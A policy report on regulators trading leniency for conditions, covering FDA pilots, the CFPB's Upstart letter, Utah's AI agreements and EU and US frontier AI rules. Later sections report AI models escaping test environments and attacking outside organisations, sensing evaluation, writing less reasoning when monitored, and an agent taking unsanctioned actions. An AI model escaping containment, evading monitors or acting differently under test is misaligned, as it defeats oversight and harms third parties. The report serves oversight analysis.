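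These products raise the question of what the FDA means by excluding serious risk. In July 2025 the agency told WHOOP that estimating blood pressure was not a low-risk function, but a year later it accepted software that proposes blood pressure drugs. The FDA's advisers had also been less comfortable with AI therapy for anything beyond mild symptoms, but Becker's Behavioral Health describes Limbic's intended patients as having significant depression or anxiety.

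The FDA's best defence is that a clinician supervises each product. For Cadence, that safeguard depends on the company itself. *Cadence Enters TEMPO* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy for device makers, explains that Cadence makes the software, runs the ACCESS organisation that uses it and employs the clinicians who approve its proposals. Dexcom supplies its product to organisations whose clinicians it does not employ. Innolitics wants to know how often Cadence's clinicians reject or change a proposal. This matters more because the ACCESS payment scheme rewards lower blood pressure and does not directly penalise overly aggressive treatment. If an older patient faints after a dose increase, the FDA would have to learn of it from the company's adverse event reports.

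Cadence's software follows a fixed protocol, which makes it easier to check than a model that works out its own doses. Becker's Behavioral Health reports that the product also uses generative AI, but Innolitics found no sign that AI sets the treatment rules.

The FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* states that the agency has not yet evaluated whether the chosen devices are effective for their intended uses. The companies' own evidence varies. Cadence (2026) advertises a 70 percent relative increase in blood pressure control among its patients. That matches a study of 23,638 people, described by Innolitics, in which the share with controlled blood pressure rose from 21.5 to 36.6 percent. The study had no control group, so some of the improvement may not be due to the programme. People often enter such programmes when their readings are unusually high, and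 their next readings tend to be lower even without treatment. Only 57 percent of patients were still measuring their blood pressure after a year.

TEMPO could reproduce this weakness on a larger scale. The FDA asks for a statistical plan but does not require a comparison group. CMS may randomly assign a small share of applicants to a control group that receives ordinary Medicare services, but it will use that group to evaluate ACCESS as a whole. The result will be an average across many organisations and devices, which will not show whether Dexcom's programme works.

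The pilot has had little time to produce results. If Dexcom reports every six months, its first report will be due around January 2027.

### Consent and ethics boards

A manufacturer in TEMPO can ask the FDA not to enforce its rules on informed consent and on institutional review boards, the ethics committees that approve and oversee research on people. The FDA has not published which rules it has suspended for each participant.

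The objection is that a TEMPO patient is much like a research subject, using a device of unproven benefit while its maker collects data to show that it works. An ordinary study of even a low-risk device needs an ethics board's approval and the subjects' informed consent. Many of the people in ACCESS are old or chronically ill, and some of those using Limbic's and SonderMind's products will be depressed.

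CMS's partial reply is that an organisation using a TEMPO device must obtain "enhanced consent", which means telling patients that the device is in an FDA pilot and that the FDA will receive certain data. Patients therefore at least learn that they are part of a test. But CMS's summary does not mention telling them that the FDA has not evaluated the device's effectiveness, which many would probably want to know. Consent also does not replace an ethics board, whose job includes stopping a study that people should not be asked to join. The FDA does review each company's plan for reducing risk, but it is also trying to make the pilot succeed.

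### Pre-Cert and the limits of the FDA's authority

The FDA had already tried another way to get software to market faster. In 2017 it chose nine companies, including Apple, Fitbit, Roche and Samsung, for a pilot called Pre-Cert. The idea was to examine the company more than the product. A developer with a good record on quality, patient safety and cybersecurity would face a shorter review, or none for its lowest-risk software, and the FDA would then monitor how the software performed in use.

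Pre-Cert never suspended any requirement. Participants' products still had to qualify through existing routes, mainly De Novo review, while the FDA tested the new method. In October 2018, three senators, Elizabeth Warren, Patty Murray and Tina Smith, asked what legal authority the agency had to go further. In its final report of September 2022, the FDA concluded that the new approach would need a change in the law.

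The difficulty came from device law. The statute requires the FDA to judge products, so a company's good record cannot replace evidence about its device. The agency could not compel participants to hand over performance data that the law did not already require. A De Novo decision also creates a new type of device that competitors can cite in their own 510(k) applications, even if the FDA has never examined their practices.

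TEMPO avoids these obstacles by postponing authorisation. Companies voluntarily supply the extra data in return for the FDA holding off enforcement, and later go through ordinary review. The FDA therefore no longer needs a legal basis for recognising a company's record. But it still doesn't have the authority it said in 2022 that it lacked, and Newberger's question about unequal treatment remains open.

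### The letter to Upstart

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces federal law on consumer lending, used a no-action letter in a similar way. Its first such letter, issued in September 2017, went to Upstart, an online lending platform whose AI model considered applicants' education and employment as well as their credit history. Such data can stand in for race, so a lender that uses them risks breaking the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The bureau's staff wrote that they did not intend to recommend action under that law against Upstart for using the model it had described. In return, Upstart had to test the model for discrimination and report who was getting loans and at what price.

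The bureau published some results in August 2019. Upstart's model approved 27 percent more applicants than a traditional model, and the average interest rate on approved loans was 16 percent lower. The bureau also said the results for minority, female and older applicants showed no disparities that called for further analysis. However, Upstart had run these tests itself, and the bureau had not replicated them.

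In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, requested quotes from Upstart for hypothetical applicants who were identical except for where they had studied. A graduate of Howard University, a historically Black institution, would have paid almost $3,500 more over five years on a $30,000 loan than a graduate of New York University. Upstart objected that a few invented applicants cannot represent a whole market, but it agreed to let a civil rights law firm, Relman Colfax, examine its model. In 2021 the firm found that Upstart approved Black applicants at a significantly lower rate than white applicants, and it looked for a version of the model that would narrow the gap.

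The gap in approval rates shows that the regulator's published summary was incomplete, and that an independent examiner with access to the model could learn more than the bureau had reported. The gap does not prove illegal discrimination, because applicants' finances also differ.

The bureau gave Upstart a new three-year letter in November 2020. In the spring of 2022, the company told the bureau that it wanted to add many variables to its model. The bureau needed time to review them, and Upstart asked to give up the letter instead of waiting. The bureau ended the letter in June 2022, about seventeen months early, and abandoned its policy on no-action letters that September.

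Upstart valued the freedom to update its model more than protection from enforcement. When a regulator makes leniency depend on reviewing changes to an AI product, other participants could make the same choice, particularly if the product changes every few weeks and enforcement seems unlikely.

### Utah's agreements

A 2024 Utah law created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and lets it sign "regulatory mitigation" agreements with companies that want to test AI products. An agreement can reduce fines or give a company time to correct a violation before the state penalises it. It normally lasts up to twelve months, with one possible extension. Applicants must show that they have the expertise and money to run the test, and a plan to monitor its risks. Participants must report any harm to consumers immediately, and the office can remove them because of that harm.

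The first agreement, in late 2024, was with ElizaChat, which was developing a mental health app for teenagers. If the app began giving therapy that only a licensed professional may provide, the company would have 30 days to fix the problem before facing penalties.

A bolder agreement, made public in January 2026, lets the health technology company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. A patient in Utah answers questions about a drug that a doctor has already prescribed, and the software either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or refers the patient to a doctor. The agreement covers about 190 common drugs and excludes controlled substances such as opioids. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the software may issue renewals in that class on its own.

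That last condition is unusually good because it ties the company's freedom to the number of real decisions a human has checked, so a class of drug that few people request stays under supervision for longer. It is less useful for catching rare mistakes. If the software made a dangerous error once in 1,000 renewals, the first 250 would have about a 78 percent chance of containing none.

The accuracy figure that accompanied the launch came from Doctronic, which reported that its AI's treatment plans matched doctors' plans in 99.2 percent of 500 urgent care cases. Renewing a blood pressure drug is a different task from planning urgent care treatment, and matching a doctor's plan does not guarantee a good outcome for the patient. The state planned to measure safety, cost, and whether patients got their refills on time and kept taking their drugs.

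Utah's promise also covers only Utah's rules. The FDA could still decide that software that issues prescriptions is a medical device, and the state's agreement would not protect Doctronic from federal enforcement.

### Which conditions anyone checked

The four programmes compare as follows:

| | TEMPO | Pre-Cert | Upstart's letter | Utah and Doctronic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Eligibility** | US-based makers of devices without serious risk; about ten in each of four areas | Nine software developers | One lender | One company, under a state programme open to others |
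| **Evidence at entry** | Safety data and a reasonable expectation of benefit | The company's record on quality and safety | A description of the model and its risks | A plan to monitor risks; the company's own accuracy data |
| **What the regulator relaxed** | Premarket review and possibly rules on research and quality | Nothing | Enforcement of a fair-lending law | State rules on who may renew prescriptions |
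| **Limits on use** | Care under ACCESS only | Not applicable | The model described in the letter | About 190 drugs, for patients in Utah |
| **Reporting** | Interim reports, for example every six months | Voluntary data sharing | Lending results and tests for discrimination | Immediate reports of harm; doctors check early renewals |
| **Duration** | Agreed with each company | 2017 to 2022 | Three years, then renewed | Up to twelve months, with one extension |
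| **How it ended** | Still running | The FDA concluded that it needed a new law | Upstart asked to leave | Announced in January 2026 |

Regulators checked the entry conditions most carefully, because a company had to satisfy them before it got anything. They did less to check later conditions. The consumer bureau collected Upstart's results but did not reproduce them. It did enforce the limit to the model described in the letter, and that limit led the company to withdraw. Utah's check on early renewals is the only one of the four that pairs a human decision with the AI's in every case, at least at first.

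Upstart is the clearest case of a participant losing its protection, and it gave that protection up by choice. No regulator in these programmes appears to have expelled a company for breaking a condition. The companies may all have complied, but a regulator that has promoted a pilot also has a reason to overlook a missed milestone. Expulsion would be legally simple, since courts seldom hold an agency to a promise of non-enforcement, but it would be harder in practice once patients relied on the product.

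Regulators learned more from some programmes than from others. The FDA learned from Pre-Cert mainly about the limits of its own powers, which the senators had questioned four years earlier. The consumer bureau learned that a model using unconventional data might widen access to credit, although the quality of this evidence depended on Upstart's own testing. The bureau could not easily have found this out if fear of enforcement had kept lenders from trying such models.

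The FDA should learn more from TEMPO than from the wellness policy. It will know which devices are on sale and what their makers promised to achieve, and it will receive reports when something goes wrong. A conventional trial could provide more convincing evidence of effectiveness, but it would usually follow fewer people for less time, and under closer supervision than most Medicare patients get.

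The FDA will get its data from companies that agreed to be monitored. Dexcom must collect data because it claims its programme can help screen for diabetes. A rival could sell a non-invasive glucose sensor as a wellness product, make no such claim, and send the FDA no data. As long as the unconditional policy remains open to similar products, a company that doubts its product's accuracy has good reason to choose that policy over TEMPO.

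## Leniency already offered to frontier AI developers

A regulator can relax enforcement only if there is a rule to enforce. The FDA could offer leniency to Dexcom and the other TEMPO companies because device law already required the agency to review their products. Frontier AI developers had few duties specific to their models until August 2025, when the European Union's AI Act began to apply to general-purpose AI models. California's law took effect in January 2026, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027. Congress has not passed a comparable law. The EU has therefore had rules it could enforce leniently, while most American proposals offer developers a different kind of relief.

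### What the laws require

The AI Act places its duties on the provider, which is usually the company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market under its own name. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines for these companies lists what every provider must do. It must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. (Open-source models are exempt from some of this.)

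Providers of the most advanced models must also test them (including with simulated attacks), assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Systemic risks include cyberattacks and loss of human control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Act presumes that a model is among the most advanced if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

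The Commission can fine a provider that breaks these rules up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also order the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

The three state laws apply mainly to large developers:

- **California's SB 53** requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and the law protects whistleblowers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.
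- **New York's RAISE Act** uses the same revenue threshold and also requires a published framework, but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives the maximum fine for a first violation as $1 million.
- **Illinois's SB 315** resembles the other two but adds annual independent audits from 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require them.

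A promise not to enforce is worth about as much to a company as the penalty it removes. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue faces a maximum fine of $600 million in the EU and $1 million per violation in California, so it has far more reason to bargain with the EU.

### The Code of Practice and the first year

The AI Act states its duties in general terms. To show providers how to meet them, the EU published a voluntary Code of Practice on 10 July 2025, three weeks before the duties began to apply. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which is for the most advanced models.

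A company that signs the Code can use it to demonstrate compliance with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Meta refused, and ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching* reports that it complained of "legal uncertainties" and of measures that went far beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter in 2025, so it had to show compliance on transparency and copyright by other means.

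The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, also offered signatories a grace period. If they did not carry out every commitment at once, the office would treat them as acting in good faith and work with them towards full compliance. The Commission's FAQ on the guidelines states that in the first year the office "will not consider" such companies to have broken their commitments, which is close to a promise. But its *General FAQ* on the Code says only that the office "will not necessarily" do so, which leaves it free to object to a company that has barely started.

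A speaker in Tech Policy Press' *How the EU's Voluntary AI Code Is Testing Industry and Regulators Alike* said that the Commission first made the offer in private meetings with model providers and acknowledged it only after the press found out. The speaker also said that the Commission badly wanted companies to sign the code because some politicians were calling for parts of the Act to be delayed.

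Signatories gained less from the grace period than its wording suggests. According to the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, the Act had already postponed the Commission's enforcement powers until 2 August 2026. In the first year, the AI Office could not have fined any signatory of the voluntary Code, such as OpenAI, or any non-signatory, such as Meta, for breaching the Act. The grace period may still have reassured companies that feared the office would later use broken commitments against them if they signed.

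The more durable advantage of signing is lighter scrutiny. The Commission's oversight of signatories focuses on whether they follow the Code. A company that has not signed must report the measures it has taken and explain how they satisfy the Act, for example by comparing them with the Code point by point. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office knows less about what the company does. The Act also requires the Commission to consider a company's commitments under the Code when setting a fine.

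Signatories remain bound by the law and can leave the Code at any time. The arrangement still has several features of conditional non-enforcement, including an entry requirement, continuing duties to disclose information and, for the grace period, an end date.

### What the AI Office did with its powers

The grace period ended on schedule, but the Service Desk comments that "in one important way, nothing changes in August". The AI Office still prefers to start with what it calls "technical compliance dialogues", and it uses its formal powers where these are not enough.

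In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, complained that Europe had responded with "silence", according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

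The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, describes supervision before then as "very cooperative" in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office asked some developers of the most advanced models how they protect those models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. A company that ignores a request can receive a second one, and then a fine.

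Not every leading developer received the security questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that this was because the Commission had already been in very close dialogue with some of them. This is ordinary enforcement discretion, and it makes sense for an office with limited staff to ask only for what it doesn't know. But Virkkunen did not name the companies, so outsiders could not judge whether they deserved to be left out.

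The Commission's tone hardened in September. According to Cornelißen (2026), *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters that providers should "get their house in order" and that the Act was "fully enforced". He also mentioned the power to recall a model.

OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the AI Office documents about the incidents. The office found them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). In November it asked for more information. The questions covered how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

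By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open that month or in January, according to Bloomberg's unnamed sources, cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Officially, the Commission had only sent requests and was still assessing the replies. It had not announced a fine against any model provider.

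Signing the Code has not kept OpenAI and Anthropic from becoming the first targets. They may have a defence unrelated to leniency. The AI Act exempts research, and some lawyers argue that the incidents are beyond the Commission's reach because both happened during testing. Stanciuc reports the opposing view, that the incidents could count as failures to assess risk properly during internal research. If the lawyers are right, the Commission has no duty here to enforce or waive, just as the FDA has none over a food diary.

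Critics outside the industry fear that the Commission will only ask questions. Uuk describes an open letter from three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The signatories want the Commission to follow its requests with model evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also point out that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check them. Upstart's no-action letter had the same weakness, since it relied on what the company declared about itself.

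### Delays written into law

The EU has also postponed some duties by legislation. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to simplify EU technology law. Its AI part postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI built into products that other EU laws already regulate, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

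These changes did not postpone frontier developers' duties as makers of general-purpose models. A developer benefits only if it also sells a high-risk system, such as a hiring tool built on its model.

A delay is harder to withdraw than a promise of leniency, though the two can look the same to a company planning a product launch. If the AI Office had grown alarmed about a signatory, it could have withdrawn its leniency by changing an FAQ. But only the EU's legislators can bring forward the date when the rules for hiring software take effect, however alarming the software turns out to be.

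| Relief | Source | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| Good-faith treatment of unfinished work on the Code | AI Office's discretion | 2 August 2026 |
| No Commission power to fine model providers | Legislation | 2 August 2026 |
| Extra time to label AI content, for systems already on sale by 2 August 2026 | Legislation | 2 December 2026 |
| Extra time for general-purpose models on sale before 2 August 2025 | Legislation | 2 August 2027 |
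| Postponed rules for high-risk systems | Legislation | 2 December 2027 |
| Postponed rules for high-risk AI in regulated products | Legislation | 2 August 2028 |

Only the first row shows enforcement discretion. In the second, the duties applied, but the Commission could not yet punish a breach. In the others, the duty starts later, so a company that waits until then breaks no rule.

### American proposals

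A federal agency cannot promise that California will not enforce SB 53, so proposals in Washington tend to rely instead on waivers of federal rules, protection from lawsuits, or preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws.

Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, introduced in September 2025, would let a company ask the White House science office to waive a federal regulation that stood in the way of an AI product. The company would have to describe the risks and sign an agreement to reduce them. A waiver would last two years and could be renewed for up to ten years in total. This goes further than an announcement that a rule won't be enforced, because a company with a waiver would not be breaking the rule.

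The bill would help companies that apply AI in regulated industries more than it would help frontier developers. The maker of an AI medical device, for example, might seek a waiver of an FDA regulation, but a developer that only releases a powerful general model is subject to few federal regulations that could be waived. The bill would also leave state laws on frontier AI in place.

Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed a liability shield in the RISE Act of June 2025. Professionals such as doctors and lawyers would remain responsible for the advice they give with the help of AI. The developer would be protected from civil claims over errors in that work if it had published a description of the model's abilities and limits, along with the instructions that shape its behaviour. The protection would not cover reckless or deliberate misconduct. The bill explicitly offers leniency in return for disclosure,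 but it would take claims away from people who might have sued, while the government would give up nothing.

A bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in 2026 would preempt some state laws, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Politico published the confidential text on 16 October. Under the bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and outside evaluators would not need a licence. Safety advocates considered the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

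In premarket review, the maker of a high-risk medical device bears the burden of proof. Under the court test in Anthropic's draft, the government would have to persuade a judge, and delay would favour release.

In December 2025, President Trump tried to weaken state AI laws by executive order. The order told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge those laws in court, and asked officials to draft a federal law that would override them. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. Developers gain only the prospect that a judge or Congress might later remove a duty, not non-enforcement or a liability shield.

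| Proposal | Form of relief | What the developer does in return |
|---|---|---|
| SANDBOX Act | Temporary waiver of federal regulations | Describes the risks and agrees to reduce them |
| RISE Act | Liability shield for errors in professionals' work | Publishes information about the model |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Preemption of some state laws | Accepts federal safety rules, including outside evaluation |
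| Executive order of December 2025 | None directly; lawsuits against state laws and a request for preemption | Nothing |

None of the four is announced non-enforcement. Preemption is closest to the statutory exclusion Congress gave wellness software. It would be as secure for developers, and therefore hard to correct if the federal rules that replaced the state ones proved too weak.

California's SB 53 already provides for a milder version of this exchange. The state can designate a federal incident-reporting standard that is at least as strict as its own. A developer that declares it will follow the federal standard then counts as complying with the state's, so it must still report incidents but does not have to report them twice.

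### Talking to competitors about safety

Frontier developers have also sought leniency under US antitrust law, which is much older and forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If two AI companies agreed to hold back a model until they had tested it further, they might reduce a danger to the public, but they would also be agreeing to keep a product from their customers.

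Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks about safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that safety work did not need to wait for one. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting an AI slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

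The claim has an obvious weakness, because executives can say similar things in public without agreeing on anything. The Supreme Court held in 2007 that a complaint must allege more than similar behavior by competitors. But even a weak lawsuit is expensive to defend, so company lawyers have a reason to keep their safety staff away from a rival's.

The lawsuit also shows why an executive branch waiver would give only partial protection. The Justice Department could promise not to prosecute certain safety talks, but private customers could still sue under antitrust law and recover three times their losses, and state attorneys general could bring their own cases. Only Congress could prevent those suits, by passing an exemption.

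Most antitrust experts who responded to a question in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance suits the easier cases. For example, regulators could confirm that two companies are not restricting what anyone can buy when they warn each other about a technique for making models ignore their safety training. An exemption broad enough to protect an agreed delay might also protect companies that used safety as a pretext for keeping out a cheaper rival.

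Companies can already describe a proposed collaboration to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge it. The letter is much like a no-action letter and does not bind private plaintiffs.

Cybersecurity offers a precedent for both approaches. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in a statement that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The next year Congress went further and exempted such sharing from antitrust law when it was done for cybersecurity purposes, but not price-fixing or agreements to divide markets.

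A similar law for AI could cover the exchange of test results, incident reports and methods of attack. It might not cover the harder case of companies agreeing to postpone a model. Guidance would help little there too, because regulators would have to decide in advance how much delay a given risk justifies, and a customer could still ask a court to reach a different conclusion.

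## Whether conditional non-enforcement could govern frontier AI

The relief that American frontier developers have sought would mostly remove rules or block lawsuits. Conditional non-enforcement would instead keep the rules and offer leniency in return for evidence and limits on use. The argument for governing frontier AI this way has five premises:

1. Developers have a binding duty, and they value its suspension enough to accept conditions in return.
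2. The regulator can check those conditions before and during a model's release.
3. If the model does harm, reports reveal it early enough for the regulator to act.
4. The regulator can credibly end the leniency once millions of people depend on the model, and can still do so to some effect if the developer has published the weights (the numerical parameters needed to run a copy).
5. The bargain yields more safety or information than ordinary enforcement.

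### A duty worth suspending

No American law requires a frontier developer to have a model reviewed before release, so a regulator cannot agree to leave such a requirement unenforced, as the FDA did for Dexcom. The state laws mainly require disclosure, and a regulator that suspended those requirements would give up the information it wanted in return.

A promise of non-enforcement from the EU would be worth more to developers, because the AI Act requires testing and carries large fines. But the Act doesn't make them wait for approval either, and waiting could cost a developer more than a fine. If a model would bring in $100 million a week, a six-month review would postpone $2.6 billion in sales. That is more than four times the largest fine the EU could impose on a company with $20 billion in annual revenue.

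A legislature that creates a review requirement might also let a regulator suspend it, partly because nobody can write detailed conditions for models that do not exist yet. With a broad duty and the power to relax it, the regulator can adjust the terms as the technology changes. However, the regulator might relax a duty that legislators meant to be mandatory, as the FDA did with e-cigarettes. A frontier AI law could reduce that danger by stating who may suspend the duty, for how long and on what terms.

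The premise is therefore false in the United States today and only partly true in the EU, but legislators could make it true.

### Checking a model that suspects a test

A regulator would probably start by asking for safety tests. Unlike a wristband, an AI model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models before release, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) on 2 December. In 96 percent of runs in one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. OpenAI found that its agents wrote down noticeably less of their reasoning after learning that a monitor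 was watching. In earlier work, AISI acknowledged that such awareness may change how models behave and so make its results less reliable.

The 96 percent figure does not show that the model behaved better because it suspected a test. A model that had the same suspicion with every real customer would have no reason to behave differently with them than in tests. The danger is a model that can tell tests from real use, which evaluators can try to prevent by making tests more realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes simulated tasks that none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from real use. This is the best reply to the objection, but the work dates from April, before Mythos 5.2, and a regulator would have to repeat it for each new model.

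UK AISI interviewed 25 experts for a report in May, and they disagreed about whether scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave provide meaningful evidence. According to the institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, existing oversight methods largely worked but relied on features of current models that were likely to erode. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of these features were weakening, some faster than they had anticipated.

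Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that even a realistic test can come too late. Outside evaluators have often seen only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face did so much earlier in development, so testing the final version could not have caught the problem. The risk also depends on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use of the model. A regulator needs someone inside the company to check these procedures.

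Anthropic and OpenAI both began to allow something like this in late 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions within set categories and decides what falls within them.

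OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. The company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a six-person team that will spend four months examining whether models try to subvert their developers' controls. The team has limited access but may explain those limits publicly. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own tests for behaviour such as deception. Sam Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot is much more restrictive, according to MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

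An evaluator with closer access can reach a different judgement from the company's, as METR's work at Anthropic shows. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. If a regulator had tied its leniency to that threshold, the outcome could have depended on whether it relied on the company's judgement or METR's.

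Outsiders cannot fully check that judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, although METR could publish its main conclusions about risk. The chair of a House of Commons committee then asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December to provide the missing information and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

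Anthropic's reason was that the information is commercially sensitive and could help other developers advance faster. That is a good reason not to publish it but a weaker reason to keep it from a regulator, since agencies such as the FDA routinely handle trade secrets. A conditional policy could require evaluators to send the regulator an unredacted report. The regulator could also choose and pay the evaluators, so they would not depend on the company for future work.

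Conditional non-enforcement would still need consistent tests. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face warned that results are hard to compare because evaluators use different methods. She also pointed out that the software around a model can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. A regulator that evaluated only the model before approving it might therefore learn little about the product customers use.

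With embedded evaluators, a regulator could plausibly check a company's procedures. It is much harder to check how a model will behave when it detects no sign of monitoring, and recent models have made this even harder.

### Whether harm shows up in time

Suppose a chatbot causes one serious injury for every million user-weeks, where a user-week is one person using it for one week. The developer first releases it to 10,000 people for 26 weeks, or 260,000 user-weeks, so the expected number of injuries is 0.26. There is a 77 percent chance that nobody is injured and the trial looks safe. If 500 million people then use the same chatbot for 26 weeks, the expected number of injuries is 13,000.

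Statisticians use the "rule of three" to work out how much a clean record proves. If no events occur in *n* user-weeks, the true rate is probably below 3/*n*. If the rate is *r*, the chance of seeing no events is about *e*^(−*rn*), which falls to 5 percent when *rn* is about 3. Any higher rate would have produced at least one event more than 95 percent of the time.

| Users over 26 weeks | User-weeks | Expected injuries at one per million | Chance of at least one | Upper bound on the rate if there are none |
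|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 260,000 | 0.26 | 23% | 11.5 per million |
| 1 million | 26 million | 26 | Almost 100% | 0.12 per million |
| 500 million | 13 billion | 13,000 | Almost 100% | 0.0002 per million |

A trial of 10,000 people with no injuries cannot rule out a rate of 11.5 injuries per million user-weeks. At that rate, a release to 500 million people would injure about 150,000 of them in 26 weeks.

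These figures hold only if the regulator hears about every injury and knows its cause. If people report only one injury in ten, the upper bound for the small trial rises to about 115 per million. Many of the injuries a chatbot might cause, such as suicides or untreated heart attacks, also happen to people who never use one. Suppose other causes produce ten such injuries per million user-weeks and the chatbot adds one. The trial would then have 2.6 expected injuries without the chatbot and 2.86 with it, a difference too small to detect. The regulator would need roughly 40 million user-weeks to distinguish the extra injuries from chance variation, or about 1.5 million people using the chatbot for 26 weeks. It would also need a very good estimate of the injury rate without the chatbot.

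A gradual release can still work for harms of this kind. If the chatbot started with a million users, the regulator would have a fair chance of noticing a problem before the chatbot reached 500 million, especially if chat logs helped to establish the cause. Some people would be injured, but far fewer than in an immediate full release.

The method fails for rare catastrophes. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance each year of helping someone cause a disaster that kills a million people. A decade without a disaster would be about 90 percent likely, so the regulator would learn very little from one. It might receive no informative report before the disaster itself. Counting user-weeks does not help either, because they are not independent. If someone publishes a technique for getting around a model's safeguards, every copy of the model becomes more dangerous on the same day.

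The best reply is that a regulator can learn from near misses, as aviation regulators do. In August 2026, for example, UK AISI reported that an AI agent it was testing had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source software project. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. They then reviewed 122 runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them. A failure that occurs in 8 percent of runs is common enough for someone reviewing them to find it long before it causes a disaster.

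Other dangers may produce no near misses. Someone who uses a model to plan a biological attack has good reason to disguise the questions as ordinary research, and nobody will file a report if the attempt fails. Incident reports are therefore a good safeguard against frequent harms, a partial one against models that first escape control in small ways, and a poor one against a single disaster that comes without warning.

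### Taking a model back

It is hard for a regulator to start enforcing a rule once people depend on the product, as the FDA found with e-cigarettes. A frontier model might be running customer service for thousands of companies and helping hospitals write their records by the time the regulator wanted to act. A developer that expected the regulator to back down would have less reason to meet the conditions for non-enforcement.

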